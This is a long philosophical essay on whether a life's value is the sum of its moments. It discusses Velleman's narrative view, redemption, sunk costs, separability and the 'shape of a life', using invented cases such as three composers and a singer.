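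In their other test, a genie offers to replace five years of past suffering with five happy years. Accepting would flatten the slope of a life that is now going well, but refusing would be strange. In Fletcher's version, a man has forgotten the first half of his life after an accident, and the second half has gone very well. He hires someone to look into his past, who calls with "Good news" that his early life was horrible, so his life has sloped upward. Fletcher also imagines parents who move from Nice Town to Underwhelming Town so that their child's life can begin a little worse and then improve. He argues that if an upward slope made lives better, the parents would have some reason to do this. Since they have none, he concludes that an upward slope doesn't make lives better.

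Glasgow argues that the slope of a life has value, but always less than the well-being given up to produce it. Fletcher finds this coherent but ad hoc, because it would be a strange coincidence if the slope's value were always the smaller of the two.

I think the arithmetic above explains the problem. Suppose the parents lower the child's first decade from 5 to 4. On the trend rule, the sum falls to 35, the bonus rises from 2 to 2.5, and the life is worth 37.5 instead of 38. The parents have done harm, but the bigger bonus seems to count in their favor. The same rule can be written as a weighted sum with no bonus, in which a point of early well-being counts for half. Removing one then makes the life worse, and nothing counts in the parents' favor. This works only while the bonus is smaller than the difference it rewards. If it were twice the difference, a happy childhood would count against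 a life. So Fletcher's argument counts against improvement as the explanation for the ranking of lives, but not against the ranking itself. His own view also avoids the problem, because it gives extra weight to the end of a life without comparing it with the beginning.

But anyone who gives different weights to different times in a life then has to explain why timing should matter, and Velleman's politician suggests that it doesn't. Fletcher has an answer, at least for the very end of life. He thinks it would be much worse to learn that someone you loved was in great pain in her last moments than to learn that she went through an equally bad episode in middle age that you never knew about. Hersch and Weltman's explanations don't obviously help here, because both pains are in the past and nobody in the comparison is choosing a future.

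He also asks us to choose between two vets. One gives dogs a painful vaccination, which they immediately forget, and a painless death. The other vaccinates painlessly and gives them a painful death. Fletcher would pick the vet who gives the painless death, and so would I, but I'm less sure that this is entirely for the dog's sake, because an owner is usually in the room when her dog dies.

The philosopher Dale Dorsey objects that if rising lives are better, rising weekends should be better too, which seems silly. Fletcher replies that a weekend is more like a chapter of a novel, and a chapter that ends badly does little harm, while a bad ending can ruin the whole book. Dorsey also imagines two people whose whole lives consist of bare pleasure from a machine, which turns the pleasure up twice a year for one of them and down for the other. He asks how it could matter which of them got the pleasure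 early. Fletcher thinks the case becomes less convincing once the machine can also cause pain, because a life that ends in pain does seem worse than one that begins with it. I agree with him about pain, but Dorsey seems right about the machine as he describes it, which suggests that the preference for improving lives isn't a preference for a rising curve as such.

Hedonists have a quicker argument against giving weight to a life's slope. Feldman asks whether the two Buttons notice the direction their lives are taking. If they do, the pleasure or displeasure this gives them is already counted in their scores. If they don't, it is hard to see how the direction affected them. Richard Kraut, who ties well-being to the quality of a person's experience, similarly counts narrative factors only where they affect experience. This argument persuades only people who already think that nothing outside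 experience can be good or bad for someone. Many people think that a man is worse off if his friends secretly despise him, even if he never finds out.

In "When the Shape of a Life Matters" (2015), Stephen Campbell raises a question that is harder to dismiss: if the shape of a life is good for someone, when is it good for her? Suppose the rising life is worth 38 points, and its six decades account for 36. The other 2 don't belong to any decade. The life doesn't have its full shape until it is over, and by then there is nobody left to benefit. Velleman can reply that the value of a whole life need not occur at any time within it. That is consistent, but it requires accepting a benefit that the person receives at no point in her life. Weighting well-being by when it occurs avoids the problem, since the extra 2 points are then ordinary well-being that counts for more, but it brings back the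 question of why the date should matter.

### One curve, three composers

Even if all these objections fail, the rules can't account for what is wrong with the second composer's life, because the other two composers have the same rising scores. Each life is worth 36.4 with the mild weights, 38 with the trend bonus and 43 if the last decade counts double. A more complicated rule wouldn't help, because any rule that uses only how well off a person was and when must give all three lives the same value.

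Someone might object that the example is unrealistic, because the composer who never writes her opera would regret it in old age. Perhaps she would. If her last two decades fell to 5, her scores would be 5, 5, 6, 6, 5 and 5, and plain addition would already put her behind, at 32, because she was unhappy. But the hard case is a composer who dies at eighty in excellent spirits with a new notebook on her desk, and the objection doesn't apply to her.

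Arrival can also occur without improvement. A fourth composer might stage her opera at thirty, after ten years of training, and then slowly decline, with scores of 7, 7, 6, 6, 5 and 5. She did what she had prepared to do, but under the trend rule her life is worth 34, less than the 38 for the composer who never began.

Giving extra weight to late goods can give someone a reason to put things off. Suppose staging the opera would add 2 points to the score of whichever decade she did it in. On the trend rule, it adds 1 point to the value of her life if she does it in her forties and 3 if she waits until her fifties. On Fletcher's view, it would be best for her to have the joy of opening night in her last conscious hours, provided she could be sure of living that long. Someone who accepted one of these rules might sensibly delay, and by that rule the delay would make her life worse only if the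 good never came.

So the three composers differ in what resulted from their learning, not in their scores or dates. Only one of them used what she had learned to write an opera. Similarly, Rozin and Stellar's students lowered Alex's rating because they had learned what resulted from his work, although every year he lived stayed the same.

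## Effort rewarded and effort wasted

The students lowered Alex's rating because of how his work turned out, which is reasonable on Velleman's theory. The theory starts from the idea that an event gets its meaning from its place in a life.

Suppose a politician struggles for years out of office. In one version of his life he then wins an election, and in another he wins the lottery and retires young. His well-being improves by the same amount in both, but Velleman thinks the election may add more to the value of his life, because he earned it and it shows that his years of struggle were worthwhile. He could have won the lottery without struggling at all.

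Velleman's argument has roughly five steps:

1. How well off someone is at a moment depends only on that moment. Later events can't change it.
2. Later events can change what an earlier event means. They can turn an effort into an investment or a waste.
3. What an event means determines how much it adds to the value of the whole life, or takes away from it.
4. Two events can improve someone's well-being by the same amount, at the same age, and still mean different things.
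5. So nobody can work out the value of a life from how well off the person was at each moment, even knowing the order of the moments.

Connie Rosati (2010), in *Narrative and Personal Good*, gives a clearer account of what Velleman seems to mean by "meaning". A later event affects the meaning of an earlier one if it affects which judgements about the earlier event are true and which emotions fit it. Once the politician wins, it is true that his years of campaigning succeeded, and he can be proud of them. After the lottery win, it isn't true, and he may reasonably feel that he wasted his time. Meaning in this sense is different from whether a life is meaningful, and Velleman allows that a meaningful life can be bad for the person who lives it.

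Externalist holists reject the first step, because they think a later success can make an earlier time better. Velleman objects with the example of someone who dies in the middle of a busy career. If ambitions that come to nothing made him worse off while he had them, he was getting steadily worse off in his last years as he acquired more of them, and nobody says this about him. An externalist can answer that what counts is the work he put into his ambitions, not the ambitions themselves. This is a little easier to believe, since people do say that such a person's last few years of work were for nothing.

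### Lessons and marriages

The third step carries most of the weight, and Velleman supports it with cases.

People think it is important to learn from their misfortunes. Suppose that, in invented units, a serious illness lowers a woman's well-being by 10 points and she learns something from it worth 4. If she had learned something worth 4 from a book instead, she would still be 6 points down. So if the value of a life were the sum of these points, a friend would have no reason to urge her to learn from her illness rather than from a book.

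By learning from the illness, she may make it valuable as a means to something good, but the value of a means adds nothing to the value of its end. Suppose an evening at a concert is worth 8 to someone. The bus that takes her there is valuable only because the concert is. If the ride were worth another 8, she would have 16 in total, and she could have had 24 by changing buses. Velleman points out that if we counted means in this way, we would have to pursue everything we want by the most roundabout route.

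A lesson learned from an illness adds no more to the total well-being in a life than the same lesson learned from a book, yet it seems to matter that it came from the illness. Velleman concludes that this is because the lesson changes the place of the illness in her life. A lesson from a book makes up for some of the loss, but a lesson from the illness means that the illness wasn't simply a loss, which he calls redeeming it. He argues that a wish to avoid repeating mistakes doesn't explain this, because people also value lessons from freak accidents and from mistakes they will never have a chance to repeat. Nor does a wish for peace of mind, because forgetting the illness would work just as well.

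This is convincing up to a point, but Velleman also suggests that redemption somehow entirely cancels the harm of the misfortune when we value the life. Suppose a man spends five years in prison for something he didn't do, and learns patience there. It would be strange to say that his life went just as well as if he had stayed free and learned patience by raising a child. Velleman needs only the weaker claim that a lesson from misfortune adds something to a life that an equally good lesson from elsewhere doesn't.

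Velleman's other main case is about marriage. In one life, you have ten bad years with someone, get divorced, and are immediately happy with someone else. In the other, the ten years are just as bad, but the relationship matures, and you are then as happy as you would have been in the new marriage. The two lives are equally good day by day, but Velleman thinks you could reasonably prefer the one in which the first marriage worked out, because there the bad years were the foundation of your happiness.

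One life might seem better only because you wanted your first marriage to succeed, and in the other it didn't. So Velleman supposes that throughout the ten years you also wanted, just as strongly, to start afresh with someone else, but never acted on it. Each ending now fulfils one old desire and frustrates the other. Velleman still prefers the ending in which the first marriage succeeds, since that is the one you struggled for. The philosopher Peter Railton told him that he had left out the desire for a life in which your efforts pay off. Velleman answered that people's preference for such a life doesn't depend on their having that desire while they live it.

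Getting something a person no longer wants seems to do them some good if they once worked for it, but not if they only wanted it. Kauppinen (2020), in *Prudence, Sunk Costs, and the Temporally Extended Self*, gives two examples. A boy of eleven wants to spend his fiftieth birthday on a rollercoaster. If he dreads the idea by the time he is fifty, the ride does him no good. In the other example, a woman tries to publish her poems and gives up, and then a friend finds her a publisher. Publication does her some good even if she no longer cares.

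The marriage case has a flaw, though. Velleman stipulates that you *regard* the first ten years as a dead loss in one life and as a foundation in the other. But he adds in a note that if a failed marriage taught you things that helped the next one succeed, your life would be better than if it had been a dead loss, which suggests that the facts matter rather than your opinion of them. A couple may believe that their bad decade made them stronger when in fact they would have been happy years earlier without it. If opinion were enough, anyone could redeem a bad decade by taking a kinder view of it. *The Nature of Diachronic Welfare* (2022), which defends what philosophers call the redemption thesis, requires both that the hardships contribute to the later success and that the person be someone who would regard them as worthwhile in light of it.

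### What became of the composers' training

Velleman concludes that a life of ambitions "conceived, pursued, and fulfilled" may be better than one in which the person keeps discarding ambitions and finding new ones, even if both lives are equally good moment by moment. On this view, discarding an ambition makes the life as a whole worse. It doesn't make the later years worse, because by then the person has new hopes, and these come true. If the first step of the argument is right, it doesn't make the earlier years worse either.

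The composer who stages her opera is like the politician who wins the election. The composer who gives up music and comes into money is like the politician who wins the lottery, and her twenty years of training look unnecessary. So Velleman can say that the first composer's life is better, even though the two lives have the same well-being scores.

The composer who never stops preparing is harder to classify, because there is no point in her life when her training becomes a waste. At thirty, it could still be the start of almost anything. Velleman observes that nearly any beginning might be the beginning of a good life, but that by middle age a person is composing the climax of one particular story, and only a few ways of continuing would make it a good one. He uses this to explain why people worry so much about their prime, but it also describes the composer's situation as her notebooks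 pile up. At seventy-five she has very few good endings left, and when she dies at eighty, her sixty years of preparation turn out to have been for nothing.

Rosati pointed out to Velleman that people sometimes regret starting a career or a relationship too late, as if the delay had permanently reduced the value of their lives. They seem to be adding up the years they lost. Velleman replied that such people regret not having begun sooner on what turned out to be a theme of their lives, rather than how well off they were when they were young.

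Velleman doesn't say whether it is worse to keep an ambition and never act on it or to drop it. If wasted effort is what counts against a life, the composer who kept preparing has three times as much of it as the one who gave up at forty. The one who gave up can also still make use of hers. Kauppinen describes Jerry, a lawyer who was addicted to drink and drugs in his twenties. Jerry can take a job helping immigrants or one helping young people, many of whom have addictions, and he would be equally happy and do equally good work in either. Kauppinen thinks he has a reason to choose the young people, because his bad years would help him understand them. Jerry didn't drink to prepare for this job, but his drinking can still end up contributing to it.

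Similarly, if the third composer used her inheritance to open a music school and taught in it, her training would contribute to something worthwhile, although not to an opera. Dale Dorsey would disagree, since according to Kauppinen he holds that people can benefit their past selves only by advancing projects those selves had or by satisfying attitudes they held. But teaching composition to children seems a perfectly good use of her training, and it would be odd to insist that her years at the conservatory were wasted because she had a different plan at the time. So preparation can be worthwhile even if it doesn't lead to what the person was preparing for.

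### Why there is no formula

Velleman calls the value of a life a "strongly irreducible second-order good". A second-order good is a good state of affairs that consists in some fact about other goods. Usually it adds no value beyond theirs. If a woman eats a good meal, it is also good that she ate it, but this second-order good is reducible to the meal and doesn't make her any better off. If it did, the fact that it was good would be a further good, and so on, and one meal would make her infinitely well off.

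Suppose two people have ten loaves between them. Some people think it is better for them to have five each than for one to have nine, though the total is the same. If so, fairness is irreducible, but someone who knows how many loaves each person has can still calculate how fair the distribution is. Velleman contrasts this with the view that a just distribution gives people what they deserve. On that view, five each might be just if both people baked, and unjust if one of them did all the baking while the other slept. Each person has the same number of loaves in both cases, so that number can't determine whether the distribution is just, which makes justice *strongly* irreducible.

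The weighted sums and the trend bonus use only amounts of well-being and their dates. John Bigelow, John Campbell and Robert Pargetter, whom Velleman discusses, write that if two people were equally well off at every time in lives of the same length, then surely their lives were equally good. Velleman replies, "Surely not," because one person's good fortune may have redeemed his earlier suffering while the other's good fortune had nothing to do with his.

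He then draws a conclusion that doesn't follow. On a weighted rule, enough childhood happiness could make up for any disaster in middle age. Velleman finds this hard to believe, and says some turns of plot may be so bad that no amount of good times could make up for them. That may be true, but his cases don't show it. Suppose someone values a life by adding up the moments and giving it 2 extra points if the person's training led to what it was for. The opera composer then gets 38 and the other two get 36, a ranking that no rule based only on amounts and dates can produce. Yet 2 more points of ordinary enjoyment would make up for the missing opera. The scores do leave something out, but enough ordinary enjoyment might still make up for it.

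Velleman also suggests that imprudence may be an excessive concern with momentary goods in general, whereas philosophers usually describe it as caring too much about goods that are near in time. Someone could give this year's pleasures and next year's equal weight and still be imprudent, because she never asked what sort of life they made. That could be true of the second composer, whose years are all as pleasant as anyone's.

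### Egg rolls, cows and death

The argument so far rests on examples, and people who don't share Velleman's reaction to them can reject it. But he also has a theoretical reason to expect that the value of a life isn't the sum of the value of its moments.

Two egg rolls aren't twice as good as one, and an egg roll with plum sauce is better than the value of each alone would suggest. Economists handle this with marginal value, which is what the second egg roll adds when you already have the first. Marginal values always add up to the total because we find them by dividing up the total. Well-being itself seems not to need this treatment, since well-being scores already reflect that the second egg roll did less good.

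Velleman disagrees, and compares momentary well-being with financial well-being. Two people with the same savings are equally well off financially, even if one is too ill to enjoy the money. We can't find someone's overall well-being by adding her financial, physical and emotional well-being, because we measure each without considering how it affects the others. Similarly, we judge how well off she is at a moment without considering how that moment bears on what came earlier or later, and we can't expect to recover this by adding up her well-being at each moment.

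One reply is that perhaps we should ignore momentary well-being when we know how a person is doing overall, as we do with financial well-being, which is only a partial measure. But the financial point of view is optional, whereas people have to live one moment after another, and Velleman takes this to be part of what they are.

The comparison explains how the value of a life might differ from the sum of the values of its moments, but it doesn't show that it does. Measuring two things separately gives the wrong total only if they interact, and Velleman has to return to the examples of elections and marriages to show that an early effort and a late success interact.

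Velleman thinks that nothing can be good in itself for a creature that can't care about it. He assumes that a cow can't conceive of itself as existing over time, so it can't care about having two good days rather than one. He concludes that a cow can be well off at a given moment, but its good moments don't add up to anything, "not even to zero", so it can't have a good life.

This leads Velleman to his view of death. Epicurus's followers argued that death can't harm anyone, because there is no moment at which a person is both dead and badly off. Velleman thinks this is true of cows, which have no life as a whole for death to spoil. But a person can care about what sort of life she has, and an early death can spoil that life without making her badly off at any moment. He also concludes that the decision when to die need not depend only on whether the time left would be good. A patient may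 reasonably accept death although she could have a few more good weeks, and another may reasonably refuse it although he has only hardship ahead. If the second composer finally began her opera at seventy-nine, it could make sense for her to endure a painful treatment that the first composer would decline.

Velleman claims that no sequence of moments is better or worse for a cow than another, which implies that ten years of pain are no worse for it than one day. He can say that each moment of pain is bad and that the ten years contain more of them, but not that the cow is worse off for having had more. Most people who have kept animals would find this absurd. Someone can still reject the claim about cows and keep the rest of his view, because a creature might need to be able to think about its life for efforts and rewards to matter to it, but not for a long pain to be worse for it than a short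 one.

### Good effort after bad

If it is better to redeem past efforts than to abandon them, people who have put a lot into something seem to have a reason to carry on with it. Economists call carrying on for this reason honouring sunk costs, and most think it is a mistake. Suppose you paid $120 to see a band tonight and someone offers you a free ticket to a band you like more. You won't get the $120 back whichever you see, so you should see the band you prefer.

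The philosopher Thomas Kelly defends part of this behaviour in *Sunk costs, rationality, and acting for the sake of the past* (2004). His main idea, according to a summary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *When is it rational to honor sunk costs?* (2004), is that the value of an action depends partly on what happens afterwards, so what people do now can sometimes redeem what they did earlier. In his example, if other people made great sacrifices for a good cause, you might reasonably prefer that their sacrifices not be in vain. Crooked Timber's *Sunk Costs* (2004) adds that, strictly speaking, Kelly is less concerned with defending the honouring of sunk costs than with defending actions that people usually describe that way.

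Kauppinen defines a past investment as a sunk cost if and only if nothing you can do, now or later, will make a noteworthy difference to its value for you. The $120 spent on the ticket is sunk, because buying a ticket takes hardly any effort and using it won't make the purchase a better one. The years you have put into a bad relationship are sunk if you are sure that it won't improve, and Kauppinen says that you should then leave at once. If there is a chance that it will improve, those years are not yet a loss.

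He also explains why the economists need an argument here. Under standard decision theory, people should satisfy their preferences, and those preferences only have to be consistent. Someone can consistently like the second band more and still prefer *seeing the first band and using the ticket* to *seeing the second and wasting it*. So economists can call this person irrational only if they claim that using the ticket isn't really worth anything. Once they make claims about value like this one, they have to consider Kelly's cases too.

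Redemption may still be harmful as advice, because the more years someone has put into a project, the lower the chance of success needed to justify carrying on. Suppose that each year of wasted effort takes 0.1 from the value of a life, and that success would mean none of the years had been wasted. Someone has spent ten years on a project and could give it five more. If she quits, she loses 1 point. If she carries on, she loses 1.5 if the project fails and nothing if it succeeds, so carrying on is better if her chance of success is above one in three. If she had already spent forty years on it, she would lose 4 points by quitting and 4.5 by failing, so carrying on would be better at any chance above one in nine.

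That is the pattern economists complain about, but the other uses of her time limit it. If quitting would let her do something worth 1 extra point, the person who has spent forty years again needs a one-in-three chance of success. But this reply works only if other goods can make up for a wasted project. If, as Velleman thinks possible, no amount of ordinary well-being could make up for some failures, then nothing else she could do would outweigh even a tiny chance of redeeming the past. So people who like his theory have a good reason to drop that part of it.

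The argument implies that the second composer should write the opera. It gives her no reason to fill another notebook for its own sake, since a notebook that leads to nothing would not make the earlier ones worthwhile and would itself be wasted effort.

In *Narrativity, Freedom, and Redeeming the Past* (2011), Ben Bradley doubts the common belief that a life is better if its later successes redeem earlier failures and sacrifices than if the successes are unrelated to them. He raises several problems for the idea that narrative features add value to a life. One of his targets is Fischer, who builds on Velleman in *Free Will, Death, and Immortality* and suggests that acting freely gives people's lives narrative value. Kauppinen mentions Bradley's objections to the general idea that how good something is in itself can depend on its relations to other things.

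Anyone who believes in redemption needs to say whether a redeemed failure leaves a person better off than no failure would have. If it does, people have a reason to fail on purpose so that they can recover. It seems better to say that redemption only reduces the damage, which avoids this problem. Effort raises a similar problem that is harder to avoid. Kauppinen holds that success is worth more to someone the more she merits it through hard work and skill. He compares a fossil hunter who plans an expedition for months and digs up a dinosaur with one who falls asleep outside a bar while a stray dog brings her the bones. The first does seem to have more to be glad about. But then it might be better to take the harder route to everything, which is close to the absurdity of changing buses on the way to the concert. Kauppinen replies that the hard way usually takes time that people could use for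 other worthwhile things, and he accepts that where it doesn't, they should take on the challenge.

### The story and the events in it

Rosati agrees with Velleman about a lot. She divides the view that narrative matters to well-being into three claims. The first is that the value of a life depends on relations among its parts as well as on the parts. The second is that these relations are narrative ones. The third is that they affect the value of the life in a way that doesn't reduce to anything else that makes lives good. She finds the first claim plausible, and her doubts are about the third.

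We can say that a pianist's success gives meaning to her early years of study, but we can also just say that she achieved something worthwhile and that doing so took years. Similarly, a doctor with a flourishing practice has carried out a rational plan of life, which is more or less what the philosopher John Rawls thought a good life consists in. In both cases, Rosati thinks that talk of stories captures nothing beyond the facts about success and failure.

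This is a strong objection to the word "narrative", but less clearly one to Velleman's cases. Jerry didn't drink in order to carry out a plan, and nobody falls ill as a step towards an aim. If it is better for such people to make something of what happened, a theory based only on whether they achieved their aims can't explain why. The explanation would have to include whether the earlier event contributed to the later success, which is a relation between two times in a life. Rosati seems right that this relation can exist without anybody telling a story. Theories of achievement may or may not be able to account for it. Portmore, in *Welfare, Achievement, and Self-Sacrifice*, discusses a view on which achieving a goal redeems the sacrifices someone made for it.

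In a later essay, Rosati (2014) says that, strictly speaking, narrative relations hold between events as a narrative represents them, not between the events themselves. If so, a theory that puts the value in narrative relations has a problem with lives that nobody narrates. Someone could have trained, written her opera and died without anyone describing the opera as the result of her training. It would be very strange if her training had gone unrewarded for that reason.

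Sometimes the telling does matter. Doody (2019) argues that it can be reasonable to carry on with a project because of what you have sunk into it, since people reasonably care whether others can tell a plausible story about them in which they haven't made a mess of things. Such a story helps them keep their reputation as good people to work with. This sensibly explains why a politician won't abandon a bridge he promised to build. It doesn't help with the second composer, because her notebooks may be private, and a change in her reputation would affect how others treat her but not what became of her work.

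Rosati also thinks that telling stories about our lives can benefit us by helping us keep a sense of our own worth and of where we are going, especially when things have gone badly. A reader who commented on the essay objected that victims of domestic abuse sometimes tell themselves that they deserve the abuse, a story that is false and harms them. The objection is fair, though Rosati writes about faithful stories. It also suggests that we have to know whether a life is going well before we can say whether a story about it is good to believe.

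### People who don't see their lives as stories

In "Against Narrativity" (2004), the philosopher Galen Strawson rejects two independent claims that, as First Things' *Narrative Selves?* explains, people often conflate. The first is that human beings ordinarily experience their lives as a story, and the second is that they ought to if they want rich and unified lives. Strawson says that he doesn't experience his own life this way, and that happy-go-lucky lives, in which people take things as they come, are among the best there are.

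Velleman's theory may still apply to Strawson even if Strawson is right about himself. Velleman says that people unavoidably see their lives as wholes as well as living in the moment, and Strawson could reasonably answer that he manages to avoid it. But the argument about cows relies on a much weaker claim, that a life can have a value for a creature only if the creature *could* care about it under some conditions. Strawson understands what it would be to care about his life as a whole, though he doesn't do it much. A man who takes no interest in his health can still be ill, and Strawson may similarly be wrong about what is good for him.

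Marya Schechtman, who has long defended a narrative view of the self, thinks that Velleman and Strawson both separate the present too sharply from the rest of life. People who tell us to live for today assume we could have the present on its own. But a person who skips work to walk in the woods enjoys it partly because she is setting aside her obligations, and a cow in the same woods has none. Schechtman thinks that even when we aren't thinking about the future, our awareness of living one finite life affects how we experience the present. She therefore rejects Velleman's idea that how well off someone is at a moment is independent of how her life is going. She also doubts that the moment and the whole life are the only two points of view, since a person can look at an afternoon from the standpoint of the week, or of her college years.

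Schechtman's example is a medical student who has to stay behind and study while her friends go on holiday. She may think of the boring work as a step towards becoming a doctor, and feel some of the satisfaction now. Or the thought may not help, and she may take her misery as a reason to do something else with her life. Her view of her life as a whole can affect how she feels now, and how she feels now can change that view. Schechtman uses this to describe how people can live well, which Velleman doesn't try to do.

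She is probably right about how it feels, and that creates a difficulty for the three composers. If the point of an exercise affects the experience of doing it, a student who believes she will write an opera enjoys something that a student with no such hope doesn't. But the second composer expects to write her opera next year, so she enjoys her afternoons in the same way as the first. The two differ in what happened next, not in how their plans looked to them at the time.

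In an example from Kauppinen, two students work hard for an entrance exam. One learns a great deal and passes, and the other can't grasp the material and fails. Both think the exam went well, and both die in accidents before the results come out. Kauppinen thinks the first student's life went better in one respect, because his work got him what he was working for. If Kauppinen is right, it is enough that the work led to the result, even though the student never found out. Someone who believes that only experiences can benefit us will say that passing made no difference to him.

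## Whether adding up moments can still account for finished projects

In Kauppinen's example, one student passes his exam and another fails, but both die before finding out. Adding up momentary well-being to get lifetime well-being seems to miss this difference, because the difference doesn't belong to any one moment. Whether it really is missed depends on what counts toward the value of a moment.

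Take a singer whose life has only two periods. She can spend the first training or at leisure, and the second performing or at leisure. Suppose the four possible lives have these values for her:

| | Then performing | Then leisure |
|---|---|---|
| Training first | 20 | 9 |
| Leisure first | 14 | 10 |

If a life's value is the sum of a fixed amount for each activity in each period, the two diagonals must have equal totals, because both contain the same activities in the same periods. But one diagonal totals 30 (20 + 10) and the other 23 (9 + 14), so no fixed amounts can produce these four values.

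Changing the scale can't make the values in the table add up. If the numbers only rank the lives, we can replace them with any others that keep the order, but training will still be better for the singer than leisure if she goes on to perform, and worse if she doesn't. Rescaling can work when there is no such reversal. Had training followed by leisure been worth 12, the values would have been 20, 14, 12 and 10. We could then have replaced them with 3, 2, 1 and 0, which do add up, since 3 + 0 = 2 + 1.

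### When a sum is possible

A period of a life is separable if the ranking of the ways to fill it stays the same whatever fills the other periods. Roughly, what it contributes doesn't depend on what the others contain. The singer's first period is not separable.

Separability makes a sum possible. In 1960 the economist Gérard Debreu published a theorem that can be applied to lives. If at least three periods matter, small changes in a life never cause sudden jumps in the ranking, and every period and every group of periods is separable, then we can give a number to each way of filling each period, so that one life is better than another exactly when its numbers have the higher total. The numbers may depend on the period, so the theorem allows a rule that counts late decades for 1.1 and early ones for 0.9. To get the plain sum, we also have to assume that it makes no difference when a good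 thing happens.

An exercise in *Separability*, a chapter of the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, suggests how much additivity simplifies valuing combinations. Someone who cares about ten independent yes-or-no questions faces 1,024 possible combinations of answers. If value is additive, twenty numbers are enough to work out the value of every combination. Similarly, if there were two ways to spend each of ten periods, we could value all 1,024 possible lives with twenty numbers.

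Another argument for adding up the periods of a life uses risk. The economist John Harsanyi applied it to groups of people, but it also works for the periods of one life. If gambles are worth their average value, and two gambles are equally good for a life whenever they are equally good for each of its periods, then the life's value must be a weighted sum of the values of its periods.

We can test the condition about periods by offering the singer two coin tosses. In the first, heads gives her training and then performing, and tails gives her leisure throughout. In the second, heads gives her training and then leisure, and tails gives her leisure and then performing. Both give her an even chance of training in the first period and of performing in the second, so someone who looks at each period separately would rank them equally. But the first toss is worth 15 on average and the second only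 11.5, because only the first ensures that she performs if she has trained.

In *Weighing Lives* (2004), the philosopher John Broome concludes that lifetime well-being is the sum of well-being at each time, with zero set at a neutral level, where living a little longer would be neither better nor worse. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, his earlier book argued that one distribution of well-being over a group is better than another if and only if its weighted total is greater. *Weighing Lives* extends this to groups of different sizes and to different times in one person's life.

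Broome doesn't take separability for granted, though. In *Population, separability, and discounting*, he raises a problem about longevity. Suppose that in one history a hundred people live for eighty years. In another, a hundred people live for forty years, and another hundred then replace them for the next forty. If everyone is always equally well off, the two histories look the same at every moment. So anyone who values each time separately and then combines the results must call them equally good, but most people think longer lives are better.

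Broome, in *The Wellbeing of Future Generations*, also calls separability between people's lives "a substantive assumption that may be questioned". His example is a world in which everyone's life begins hard and ends in a golden old age. The young and old are unequal at every time, but their whole lives are equal, so someone who thinks this inequality is bad must give up separability between lives.

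Health economists assume separability when they measure how well off a patient has been by adding up her quality-adjusted life-years (years of life weighted by health). The philosopher Anders Herlitz argues against using these totals to decide who is worse off, because they imply that a period of ill health makes the same difference whatever the rest of the patient's life is like.

The singer's case is a problem for sums of *activities*. Broome adds up amounts of well-being, and the table doesn't tell us how well off she is in each period. Suppose that a period of leisure is worth 5. Then performing after leisure is worth 9, and training that leads to nothing is worth 4. Together these make 13, but the life in which she trains and then performs is worth 20. There are several places to put the other 7 points:

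| Where the 7 points go | Training | Performing | Life as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the performing | 4 | 16 | 0 |
| To the training | 11 | 9 | 0 |
| Half to each | 7.5 | 12.5 | 0 |
| To neither | 4 | 9 | 7 |

Velleman chooses the last row, and the others all treat a life's value as the sum of the value of its moments. We could always get such a sum by dividing a life's value equally among its days, but it is hard to get one while giving a believable account of how well off someone is on a particular day.

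### Winning a trophy

Dorsey (2015), in *The Significance of a Life's Shape*, argues that people who think a life's value is the sum of the value of its moments can still accept that its shape matters. He thinks an upward slope matters only as a sign of something else, usually that the person's long-term projects went well. Jack McKeon had his greatest success in his seventies, managing a baseball team that won the World Series, while John Riggins had his at thirty-three, as a football player. Dorsey sees no reason to prefer McKeon's life just because its high point came later, since both men succeeded at what they set out to do.

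Velleman would say that such success depends on relations between different times, and that such relations can't affect how well off someone is at any one of them. Dorsey disagrees, and imagines a man who wanders into a theatre full of college athletes and somehow wins the Heisman Trophy, the award for the best player in American college football. Winning may be good for him, but the same moment would surely be better for a player who had worked towards it for years. If so, past work can affect how good a present moment is, and the 7 points can go to the singer's performing.

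Dorsey thinks that later events matter too. O. J. Simpson won the Heisman Trophy, was later tried for murder and acquitted, and eventually went to prison for other crimes. Dorsey says that winning was less good for Simpson at the time than we might have thought, because it led up to his public downfall. He adds that the benefit still came when Simpson won the trophy, and later events only helped determine how large it was.

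Since this view can rank lives in the same order as Velleman's, Dorsey concludes that the shape of a life gives us no reason to reject adding up momentary well-being. We would need some other reason to think that relations can't affect momentary well-being.

In *Additive Value and the Shape of a Life*, Brown replies that Dorsey has to claim more than this. Relations between events might raise momentary well-being and also add value directly to the whole life, in which case the sum of its moments would leave something out. So Dorsey needs to show that relations affect a life's value *only* through its moments. Brown suggests that Dorsey could appeal to simplicity and to the danger of counting the same relation twice, but thinks the stronger claim has two problems.

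The Heisman example only covers how the value of a moment depends on what came before it, but a theory of effort and reward also has to cover what comes after. Brown imagines an athlete who wins the trophy after years of training, lets it go to his head, and loses all his friends by behaving insufferably at a party a year later. It seems implausible that this made him worse off at the moment he received the trophy. If later events can do this, nobody can know how well off a person is until her life is over.

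This example may be unfair to Dorsey, whose proposal is about whether long-term projects succeed. The athlete's project was to win at football, and he did. Training is a harder case for Brown, because it is for something that may never happen.

It also isn't strange for later events to settle what was true earlier. When Beethoven's Ninth Symphony premiered in 1824, it was already his last, though nobody could know this until he died three years later. His death didn't change the premiere. But we learn nothing about how the premiere went from the fact that the symphony was his last, and Brown can reasonably insist that how well off someone is at a moment is more like how the premiere went.

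So on Dorsey's view, if the second composer never writes her opera, this can make her training at twenty-five worse for her at that age. This would be a serious problem for the view if it meant that she had been wrong about how the afternoon felt or whether she was learning anything, but it is a smaller one if it means only that the afternoon was less worthwhile than she hoped.

Brown also raises a problem about the examples that first made people care about shape, in which two lives have equal sums of momentary well-being. If those sums already include the value of relations, anyone who judges lives by the sum must say that the two are equally good. If the sums leave it out, the true sums aren't equal, and the example is no longer puzzling.

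This is right about examples that stipulate equal *well-being*. But the three composers' scores are meant to exclude relations, and the first composer's life can still seem better. Brown objects that ordinary judgements about how someone is doing may already take her past into account, which is a reason to avoid the word "well-being" when describing the case.

### Goals, effort and sacrifice

Perhaps we can avoid these problems by counting achievement as one of the good things in a life. According to Kauppinen, Simon Keller holds that reaching any goal through one's own efforts is good for a person, and better the more effort she made. T. M. Scanlon counts only rational goals. On either view, we can add the benefit on the day the person reaches the goal, so the first composer gets an extra benefit on opening night.

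If someone never reaches her goal, she doesn't get those points, but her training keeps its value. This avoids Brown's objection, but it treats never arriving as the absence of a good thing, like a holiday she never took. Preparing for an opera for sixty years is then no worse than preparing for twenty. The second composer also does as well as the third, who gave up music, and may even do better, because on Keller's view reaching any goal is good, and the second composer meant to finish each of her notebooks.

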